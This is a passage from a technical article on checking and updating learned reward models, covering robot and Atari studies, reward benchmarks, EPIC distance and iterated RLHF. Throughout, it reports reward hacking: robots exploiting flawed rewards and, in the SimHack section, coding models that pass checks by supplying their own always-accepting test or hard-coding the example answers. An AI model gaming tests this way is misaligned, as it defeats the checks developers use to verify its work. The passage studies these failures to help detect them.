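| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. During the first two passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models even did better than training directly on the true reward. This advantage was temporary, and with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

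After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, which included a perfectly accurate reward built to have low variance. Averaging variance and accuracy gave the best prediction, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, so their exact values are uncertain, but the low-variance reward shows that ranking responses correctly isn't enough for effective training.

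Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but Razin and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem. Training estimates the gradient from a small number of responses, and when the true differences are tiny, random variation between samples can hide them. Multiplying the scores enlarges the random variation along with the differences. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the trends.

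High variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast learning either. In the five-response example, the starting variance is 0.82 with the correct scores and only 0.19 with the scores that underrate the mediocre response, yet the policy learns faster with the second set. With the correct scores, the policy concentrates on the mediocre response, and the variance falls to about 0.05 by the time that response reaches 98% probability. Measuring the variance only before training would miss this drop.

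### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Both reward variance and the average that determines each advantage depend on which responses the policy writes. Razin and colleagues prove in a third theorem that the better of two reward models for training one policy can therefore be the worse one for training another. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to good response A, and the other only to good response B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B learns quickly from the first and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never A, even if both policies start with the same average true reward.

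The researchers then trained several Pythia and Llama models against four public reward models. The reward model that produced the highest true reward varied between policies. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four, had the highest reward variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most. The true reward did not rise to match, because large differences between scores help only if they mostly favour better responses.

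Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. This may be partly why scores on *RewardBench 2* strongly predict how well reward models work in best-of-n sampling but are a less reliable guide to reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* reports that reinforcement learning results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model.

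## Checking a reward model before training on it

The easiest check of a reward model is its ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons. Low accuracy means the model hasn't learned the labels, and accuracy far below that on the training pairs means it has memorised them. But the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so high accuracy is evidence only about that kind of behaviour. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever earns the most reward, including behaviour that never appeared in any comparison.

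### Accurate reward models, failed policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot must scratch a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to label the comparisons but hid from the agent.

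To get trajectories of varied quality, they took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories, and comparing every possible pair gave 52,326 labels. The test set was 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward for a million steps each. The results are averages over three random seeds:

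| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's test accuracy | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate, trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| True reward, trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True reward, trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Learned reward, trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
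| Learned reward, trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one in all three tasks, so a better optimiser would not have fixed the problem. If the optimiser had caused the failure, the good policy would have had the higher learned reward, but training would not have found it. This was mostly the case for the HalfCheetah robot with the largest dataset, where the learned reward was 816 for the good policy and only 191 for the policy trained on that reward.

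In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. States with fast joints had slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The bonus made little difference at ordinary speeds, but spinning took the joints far beyond them. The reward model correctly ordered the test pairs in which one trajectory reached the target and the other just folded the arm, but those pairs contained nothing like the spinning.

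In the Feeding task, the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the reward model learned to use the signed difference in their positions. Suppose positions in front of the mouth are positive and positions behind it negative. As the spoon moves from 10 cm to 0, both measures improve. At −10 cm, the distance is as bad as it was at the start, but the reward model scores the signed difference even higher than at 0. In most training trajectories the spoon approached from the front, so the data did little to distinguish the two measures. The scratching robot made the same mistake and also turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

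More data helped only in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, the success rate never exceeded 1.3%.

### What made the errors worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs, the labels and the reward model itself.

**Distractor features** are inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as the joint speeds in Reacher. Removing distractors in Reacher improved performance almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading input there was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the true reward does depend on.

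**Label noise** lowered the policy's performance while the reward model's test accuracy stayed high. One simulated labeller made mistakes mainly on close comparisons and mislabelled less than 3% of pairs, one gave less weight to earlier moments, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and one flipped 10% of the labels. The labeller that made mistakes on close comparisons and the one that skipped poor pairs produced reward models at least as accurate as the one trained on perfect labels, but the resulting policies were far worse. One set of reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

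Model capacity had no consistent effect. A larger network steadily improved the policy only in Feeding with the largest dataset, and it tended to make the policy worse when the dataset was small.

**Partial observability** means that the reward model's input lacks some of the information the labels depend on. In a separate set of Feeding runs, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's input included the food and 4% when it didn't. In the second case, the robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information mattered only for judging the behaviour.

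None of these remedies worked for Itch Scratching. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model's inputs already contained enough information to determine whether a scratch had occurred, but the policy improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded this directly.

The study used simulated labellers and small networks with a few dozen inputs, so its success rates don't carry over to language models. It does show that neither accuracy in the high nineties nor tens of thousands of labels is enough to make a reward model safe to optimise.

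One successful run isn't enough to show that a reward-learning method is reliable. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks with misleading features planted in the data. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples whenever it moves. The expert goes to the goal and stops, so still water is a sign of success in the training data, but the agent could get still water by stopping anywhere. Over five runs of the standard method on a version with lava to avoid, the average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some reward models learned the goal and others learned the planted feature. Training on one of the simpler tasks takes about two and a half hours on one GPU, so a developer can test a reward-learning method this way with little compute, but can't test a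 finished reward model.

### The available checks and their costs

| Check | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | New labels for behaviour the current policy produces | Labellers' time, again whenever the policy changes |
| Saliency map | The reward model's weights | Little computing, but an expert has to interpret the map |
| Paired inputs | A guess about what might mislead the model | Writing and checking the pairs |
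| Distance from the true reward | A known true reward | Little computing, but rarely possible outside experiments |
| Public benchmark | Nothing else | Minutes on one GPU |
| Best-of-n trial | An independent judge of quality | Generating n responses to every prompt |
| Short training run | An independent judge and a working training system | From a few GPU-hours to several hundred |

Measuring a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own outputs fills the most obvious gap in an ordinary test set. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on public comparisons can be much less accurate on these outputs. A developer can also use the same samples to calculate the harm-aware accuracy and reward variance described earlier. But an untrained Reacher policy doesn't spin at full speed, so labelling its trajectories would not have revealed that error. The developer would have to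 repeat the check on trajectories from partway through training.

### Saliency maps and edited inputs

A saliency map shows which inputs most affect a reward model's output. The usual method computes the derivative of the reward with respect to each input. For images, another method blurs one region at a time and records how much the reward changes. In Tien and colleagues' Feeding task, a correct reward model's derivative with respect to the spoon's position would change sign as the spoon passed the mouth. The learned model's derivative stayed almost constant, which explains why the robot kept moving the spoon past the mouth.

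*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) combines saliency maps with edited inputs to examine a reward model in a simple grid environment. At the start of each episode, a coin flip places a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earns 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The reward model takes as input pictures of the grid before and after each move. The researchers trained it directly on the true reward, which should be easier than learning from human judgements.

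The correct rule is to find the goal in the first picture and check whether the agent covers it in the second. The saliency map showed that the reward model paid almost no attention to the first picture. The agent hides the goal when it arrives, so the researchers guessed that the model had learned a shortcut: output 0 if a goal is visible in the second picture and 1 if not. They tested this guess with pictures that could never occur in the environment:

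| Edited picture | Correct reward | Reward model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | Strongly negative |

In the original environment, a policy trained on this wrong reward did as well as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues then placed goals in both corners permanently. The reward model now gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else, but reaching a goal was still the best option, and the policy did almost as well. They also describe a change that would cause a failure, though they did not test it. If the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object, where the true reward is 0.

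A saliency map can reveal that a reward model has learned a wrong rule, but not whether the rule will do any harm in a particular environment. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, the reward model had learned to rely on the score display. Removing the display made the model's output much noisier, but a policy trained on the noisy reward still got roughly comparable scores.

Edited inputs are easier to apply to language models. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says a presentation went badly. One reply is sympathetic and contains a bulleted list, while the other is clinical and a single paragraph. A reward model that simply favours lists would still choose the right reply. To check for this bias, a developer could score the sympathetic reply with and without the bullets, keeping the words the same. The scores should be nearly equal, and a large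 gap would measure how much reward the policy could gain just by adding bullets. Similar pairs can test for biases towards length, flattery or a confident tone, but they reveal only the biases that somebody thought to test.

### Distance between reward functions

When the true reward is known, as in a simulation, a researcher can compare the learned reward with it directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC) distance for this purpose. EPIC ignores changes of scale, added constants and potential shaping, which simple subtraction would wrongly count as errors.

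The first step removes any shaping by replacing each reward function R with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S, A and S′ are situations and actions drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R changes the terms in the bracket by exactly the opposite amount, so C(R) stays the same. The last term is a constant, and *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) notes that it can be left out in practice.

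The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. In the earlier game with three outcomes worth 0, 6 and 10, if each outcome counts equally and there is no shaping, a reward model that outputs 100, 160 and 200 has a distance of 0. One that outputs 0, 6 and 20 has a correlation of 0.94 and a distance of 0.17, and one that swaps the values of the last two outcomes has a distance of 0.40. The model that made the agent take a bad coin flip is the one with a distance of only 0.17.

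EPIC distance depends heavily on the coverage distribution. Tien and colleagues compared two sizes of reward model on the trajectories used for reward learning and on those the policy encountered during reinforcement learning. The larger model was closer to the true reward on the reward-learning trajectories (0.21 against 0.23) but further away on the policy's trajectories (0.71 against 0.60), which means it was essentially uncorrelated with the true reward there. Noisy labels had the same effect on a smaller scale. But when the reward model's input left out the food, its distance was 0.68 even on the reward-learning data, so EPIC would have revealed the problem before any policy training.

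*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises the definition because its first step combines situations at random and can require rewards for impossible transitions, such as an arm jumping across the room. A learned reward model has not been trained on such transitions, so its output for them may be meaningless. The paper's alternative, DARD, accounts for the environment's dynamics.

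*STARC* (2023) criticizes EPIC's guarantee that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose, because the limit is an absolute amount rather than a share of the available reward. If all policies earn nearly the same true reward, an agent can stay within this limit and still lose everything it could have gained. The EPIC distance between two rewards can also be above zero even when they rank every policy identically. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the STARC distances give both an upper and a lower limit on the loss.

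Without a true reward, a developer can still measure the distance between two reward models trained on different data. A large distance means that at least one of them is wrong, but two models that are close together may both have learned the same mistake.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Public benchmarks test reward models on comparisons with known answers. *RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts in six categories: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In the first five, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The ties category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To get full marks on these, the reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger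 than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling, but the relationship was much weaker in 17 PPO training runs. Those runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on the evaluation tasks before training. *RM-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, also found that higher-scoring reward models produced larger best-of-n gains on code and maths.

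| Reward models | Runs | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts, fair to good score | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, matching prompts, poor score | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

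The benchmark identified the bad reward models, some of which the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed labels. Its scores did not help choose among the nine in the first row, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The three reward models with the highest scores barely improved the policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct are both fine-tuned from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so different fine-tuning was enough to cause the problem. Older benchmarks showed the same pattern.

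One likely reason is that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own model family, which the researchers confirmed on 977 prompts. They advise developers not to download a high-scoring reward model but to copy its training recipe, starting from a model in their own policy's family and using their own prompts. The benchmark takes about 8 minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, while each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, so the benchmark is useful for discarding poor candidates before longer tests.

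Newer benchmarks have had mixed success. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge responses by an individual user's preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Two earlier personalised benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The published figures are consistent with a ranking of six reward models, and if so, none of these correlations is distinguishable from chance.

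Lai and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. On *RewardBench 2*, for example, they scored 87.9% and 88.5%. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

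The difference was in the models' reasoning. The researchers had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write a reference explanation for each correct choice and check whether the reward model's reasoning matched it. RRM-32B's reasoning failed this check in 37% to 62% of the cases it had labelled correctly, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. The share of cases with both the right choice and reasoning that passed the check correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

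The comparison covered only about seven reward models, so those high correlations probably depend a lot on the one collapsed policy. The new measure did not reliably separate the closer cases. For example, extra training on labels alone lowered the 14-billion-parameter reward model's share of fully sound judgements from 44.5% to 40.1% on one benchmark, but a policy trained against the resulting model scored 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 with the original. The method also works only for reward models that explain their choices, and it assumes that the explanation reflects how the model made the choice.

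### Trial runs

A best-of-n trial tests the reward model on the actual prompts and policy without any training. The developer samples n responses to each prompt, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and has people or another independent judge compare it with a randomly chosen response. If the selected responses get worse as n increases, the reward model is overrating poor responses that the policy can already produce. Good results are weaker evidence that the reward model will work in training. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, the Llama-based reward models had the best results in best-of-16 sampling but were among the worst in PPO. Sampling also can't reveal behaviour that the starting policy almost never produces.

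A short training run does reach new behaviour. Developers can adapt Tien and colleagues' test for optimiser failure to tasks with no known true reward, as long as they have some trajectories or responses that people consider good. After the run, the reward model scores these examples and the trained policy's behaviour. If people judge the policy's behaviour to be worse than the examples but it scores higher, the reward is wrong. If they judge it to be worse and it scores lower, the run hasn't optimised the reward well enough to test it. The human judgement is essential, since the reward curve in the collapsed R-Align run looked healthy throughout. A clean result applies only to the amount of training in the trial, and training a new agent from scratch can expose errors that a continued run misses.

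### Predicting the outcome without the run

Two methods from autumn 2026 try to avoid the full training run. The first, PoEM, uses policies that somebody has already trained on other rewards. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, start from the same link between reward and best policy as DPO. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, the best policy for it is therefore

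$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha_k}$$

Suppose training for helpfulness made a response four times as likely and training for brevity made it half as likely. A reward that adds the two, with a weight of 1 on each, then makes the response twice as likely, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. PoEM finds the weights for an unfamiliar reward model by scoring a small set of responses with it and fitting those scores to the old policies' log ratios. The quality of the fit on held-out responses, called coverage, indicates how far to trust the prediction.

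In one test, Hamidieh and colleagues used policies trained on five smaller reward models to predict the result of training a small language model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. The predicted policy matched the real policy's increase in reward, and its distribution was closer to the real policy's than a second training run's was. In tests on other unfamiliar rewards, 3 of 23 predictions with high coverage failed badly, compared with 15 of 27 with low coverage. The preview lets a developer read sample responses before training. But Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether it predicts unintended effects, and they warn that it could miss rare exploits absent from the scored responses. If none of the old policies has learned an exploit, such as spinning an arm, no combination of them is likely to show it.

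The second method, published in October 2026, predicts reward hacking itself. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit a loophole. They trained models to write programs and planted one of two loopholes in the reward. In the first, the model could supply its own test function and make it accept anything. In the second, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt, so the model could write their answers into the program.

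SimHack doesn't simulate the neural network. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that the policy writes a correct, a hacking or some other response. At each simulated step it does the following:

1. It draws responses for the prompts scheduled at that step, using the stored probabilities.
2. It calculates how far each response's reward is above or below the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
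3. It adjusts the probabilities for all prompts, because learning to hack on one problem can spread to others. It learns the size of these effects from records of real training runs.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted and actual orders of the set-ups had a rank correlation of 0.85. Estimates based on five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, because the onset varies so much between runs. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one large run takes about 49, so the simulator needs less compute than real runs after a few set-ups, not counting the compute used to sample the starting policy.

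The policy's hacking rate before training did not determine the onset of hacking, and a policy that hacked more at first could take longer to reach the halfway point. Sampling more responses per prompt and putting easy problems first both made the onset earlier. Four problem orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders.

SimHack covers only rewards based on automatic tests, with loopholes that the researchers knew about and could detect. Deng and colleagues did not test a learned reward model. Applying the method to one would require a way to label each response as hacking or not, and earlier runs with the same kind of hacking. A developer checking a new reward model usually has neither, because its errors are still unknown.

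## Keeping the reward model fixed or updating it during training

Some errors in a reward model become apparent only when the policy starts to behave during training in ways that nobody has labelled. Developers can keep the reward model fixed (a frozen reward model) or label some of the new behaviour and refit the reward model as training continues.

Freezing the reward model is simpler because the labellers finish before reinforcement learning begins and the policy has one unchanging target. Updating it requires labellers throughout the run, and each change to the reward makes part of what the policy has learned out of date, but the new labels cover behaviour the policy has reached. In Tien and colleagues' Reacher task, for example, a labeller who saw clips of the spinning arm would have marked them as worse than clips of an arm reaching the target, and a refitted model would have given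 them a lower score.

### Labelling throughout the run

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system updates the reward model continuously, while the policy trains and people label pairs of clips. Each clip lasts one to two seconds. Labellers can pick a winner, call a tie or skip the pair, and the system discards skipped pairs.

The first comparisons use clips from an untrained policy, which acts at random. In the Atari games, the reward model is trained for 200 passes over these comparisons before the policy starts to learn. Otherwise, the policy might get permanently stuck in bad behaviour learned from a meaningless reward.

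From then on, people provide labels at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps taken. Each doubling of the training time therefore gets the same number of labels. For example, there are as many labels between one and two million steps as between ten and twenty million. The early labels give the policy a usable reward from the start, and the later ones let the reward model adapt to new situations.

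The system trains three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and uses the average of their outputs as the reward. To get more useful comparisons, it also draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and shows people the ones on which the three models' predictions differ most. On some tasks, this method worked less well than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues later went back to random choice because selecting pairs this way didn't improve their results and slowed down the reward model's updates.

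Christiano and colleagues tested the system on eight simulated robot tasks. Many simulators end an episode when the robot falls over, which reveals part of the goal, so the researchers removed these endings. With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, although results varied more between runs. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest this is because the learned reward also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier. Labels from people were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones, except on the four-legged Ant, where they were clearly better. The instructions for that task had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help the agent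 learn.

The Atari games were harder, and results varied by game. With 3,300 simulated labels, the agent matched or came close to true-reward training in BeamRider and Pong, learned more slowly in Seaquest and Q*bert, and never caught up in Breakout and Space Invaders. Training on 5,500 human labels per game often worked only about as well as training on 3,300 simulated ones. Labelling errors and disagreement between contractors may explain part of this difference. Contractors' uneven work rates may also have contributed, because their labels could bunch together at a few stages of training.

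The method also worked for goals that have no score. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. For Atari, the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

### When all the labels come first

To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained reward models only on comparisons from the beginning of training, using the same total number of labels (700 for the robot tasks and 5,500 for the Atari games). The resulting policies did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the ball went back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely.

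The researchers' explanation is that the policy encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, a policy that moves at random misses most balls and rarely wins a point. A reward model can learn from its clips that missing is bad, but few of them show that winning is good. An agent that returns every ball therefore already does everything the model has been trained to reward. If labelling had continued, people would have compared clips of rallies in which nobody scored with clips of points won, and would have preferred the clips of points won.

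### Adding demonstrations in Atari

A reward model learns little from comparisons if the policy never does anything worth rewarding. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent exploring at random hardly ever scores, so most pairs of clips show equally poor play. Ibarz and colleagues therefore combined comparisons with recordings of an expert player in nine games.

The policy first learns to imitate the expert. It then plays for a while, and the labeller compares 500 pairs of clips from this play, with each clip about 1.7 seconds long. The reward model trains on these comparisons, and the policy trains on the demonstrations again, now with predicted rewards. Training then continues for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. The reward model stays fixed during each round, then trains on all the labels so far, including new ones from that round.

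The full schedule has 6,800 labels, which take a person about nine hours to provide. Roughly 1,800 of the 6,300 labels after the initial batch fall in the first five million steps, and only about 250 in the last five million, according to the published formula. Human labellers labelled new clips about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, so the reward model always lagged a little behind the policy.

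In some runs, the system also generated 1,000 extra comparisons automatically by pairing each early clip from the agent with a random clip from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better. The table gives average scores for these runs, with simulated labels for the other comparisons, next to the scores of the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Learned reward | True reward |
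|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Training on the learned reward worked better than training on the true one in Pong and Private Eye, although the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. It worked much worse in most other games. Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

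### Training a new agent on the finished reward

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agent that had trained alongside the reward model, even though having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made its task easier.

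In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The researchers link these failures to imprecise timing in the learned rewards. Each label applies to a whole clip of 25 steps, so it doesn't show which step earned the points. The reward model may spread the reward over the moments before and after the scoring event, and an agent could then collect it by repeating those moments without scoring.

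In the original runs, the game score also sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. But once the agent exploited a loophole often enough, clips of it appeared among the new comparisons. The labeller marked them down, and the next updates could close the loophole. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model.

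When a reward model and an agent are trained together, the agent's good performance is weak evidence that the reward model is good, because at each stage the reward model only had to be roughly right about what the agent was doing at the time. A series of imperfect rewards can lead an agent to play well even if the last one would mislead an untrained agent.

### The retraining test

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained an agent and a reward model together, froze the reward model, trained a new agent on it from random starting parameters, and measured both agents by the true reward.

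Their main experiment used the simulated HalfCheetah robot, which earns reward for running fast without wasting effort. Every reward model learned from 2,000 simulated comparisons, collected in 50 rounds of 40. The researchers varied how long the first agent trained between rounds, so its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new agents on each reward model.

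More training between rounds raised the first agent's returns but lowered those of the new agents, which did worst with the reward models from the longest runs. A developer who looked only at the first agent's returns would have picked the reward model that was worst for training new agents.

McKinney and colleagues suspect the comparisons are the cause. An agent that trains for a long time between rounds soon runs well. In the eight-million-step run they examined, almost all the clips showed good running, whereas the clips from a one-million-step run covered every level of performance.

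For example, suppose the true reward is the robot's speed, from 0 to 10, and 95% of the clips show speeds between 8 and 10. The reward model's loss is summed over all the comparisons, so the model lowers it mainly by learning to tell 8 from 10. The few early comparisons in which 2 beat 0 are still in the dataset, but they have little weight, and hardly any comparisons pair 2 with 8. The network may give 0, 1 and 2 nearly the same score, or even rank them backwards.

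The first agent no longer needs the reward model to distinguish between low speeds, because it got past them in the early rounds. A new agent starts at 0, and its first updates depend entirely on those distinctions. If the scores are the same across low speeds, it learns very slowly, and if they fall as speed rises, it learns to stand still. The HalfCheetah labels came mostly from good running, so the reward model couldn't be used to train a new agent. Pong had the opposite problem, since most of the labels came from bad play and the model couldn't score good play accurately.

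The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. McKinney and colleagues repeated the test in a 10-by-10 grid with a single goal, and longer training of the first agent did not make the new agents worse, although the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards started to grow after 400,000 steps. They suggest that a gradual decline is unlikely in such a small environment, because the first agent either finds the best policy in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely.

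### Spurious rewards in places nobody labelled

Retraining failed in a different way in another gridworld. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inner and an outer half, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. The first agent mostly stays there, so the outer half gets few labels. The reward model still predicts a reward for every outer square, and some of those predictions are high by chance.

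With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks as the reward, every new agent did at least as well as the first agent. The first agent performed about the same in both cases, so the difference appeared only after retraining.

Averaging helps because the networks make different accidental errors. Suppose the scores of 200 unlabelled squares are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.7 on average. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the highest score to about 1.2. If the best labelled square scores 2, a new agent trained on a single network would go to an unlabelled square, but one trained on the average would stay on the labelled squares. Averaging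 would not remove a mistake that all five networks had learned from the labels.

These failures matter to anyone who plans to reuse the reward model with a better algorithm, a larger policy or a new robot, but a developer who only wants the first agent can discard the reward model and ignore them. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose rewards can't train a new agent is really a way of learning policies, and they urge researchers to report retraining results. Their tests used simulated labels and simple true rewards, so the specific remedies may not carry over to harder tasks.

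### Repeated rounds for language models

Developers of language models often update the reward model in a few large rounds. In each round, they collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, train a new reward model and optimise the policy against it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what each round should keep from the previous ones.

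They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the better one. They trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on these labels, then optimised the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policy could overoptimise. They repeated most configurations eight times.

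| What carries over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only; all rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Reward models | Latest only; average score; lowest score; average of the parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | Original policy; previous round's policy; a mixture | Original policy was most reliable |

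In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original policy no longer collapsed, whichever comparisons the reward model was trained on, even if they came only from the latest round. A reward model trained only on the latest round had no more labels than the first-round model, so the improvement must have come from which outputs were labelled.

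Using the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold scores, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the reward model was trained on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Using 1,000 comparisons sampled from all rounds was only slightly better than using the latest 1,000, so most of the advantage of pooling probably came from the extra data. However, pooling makes training the reward model take longer in every round.

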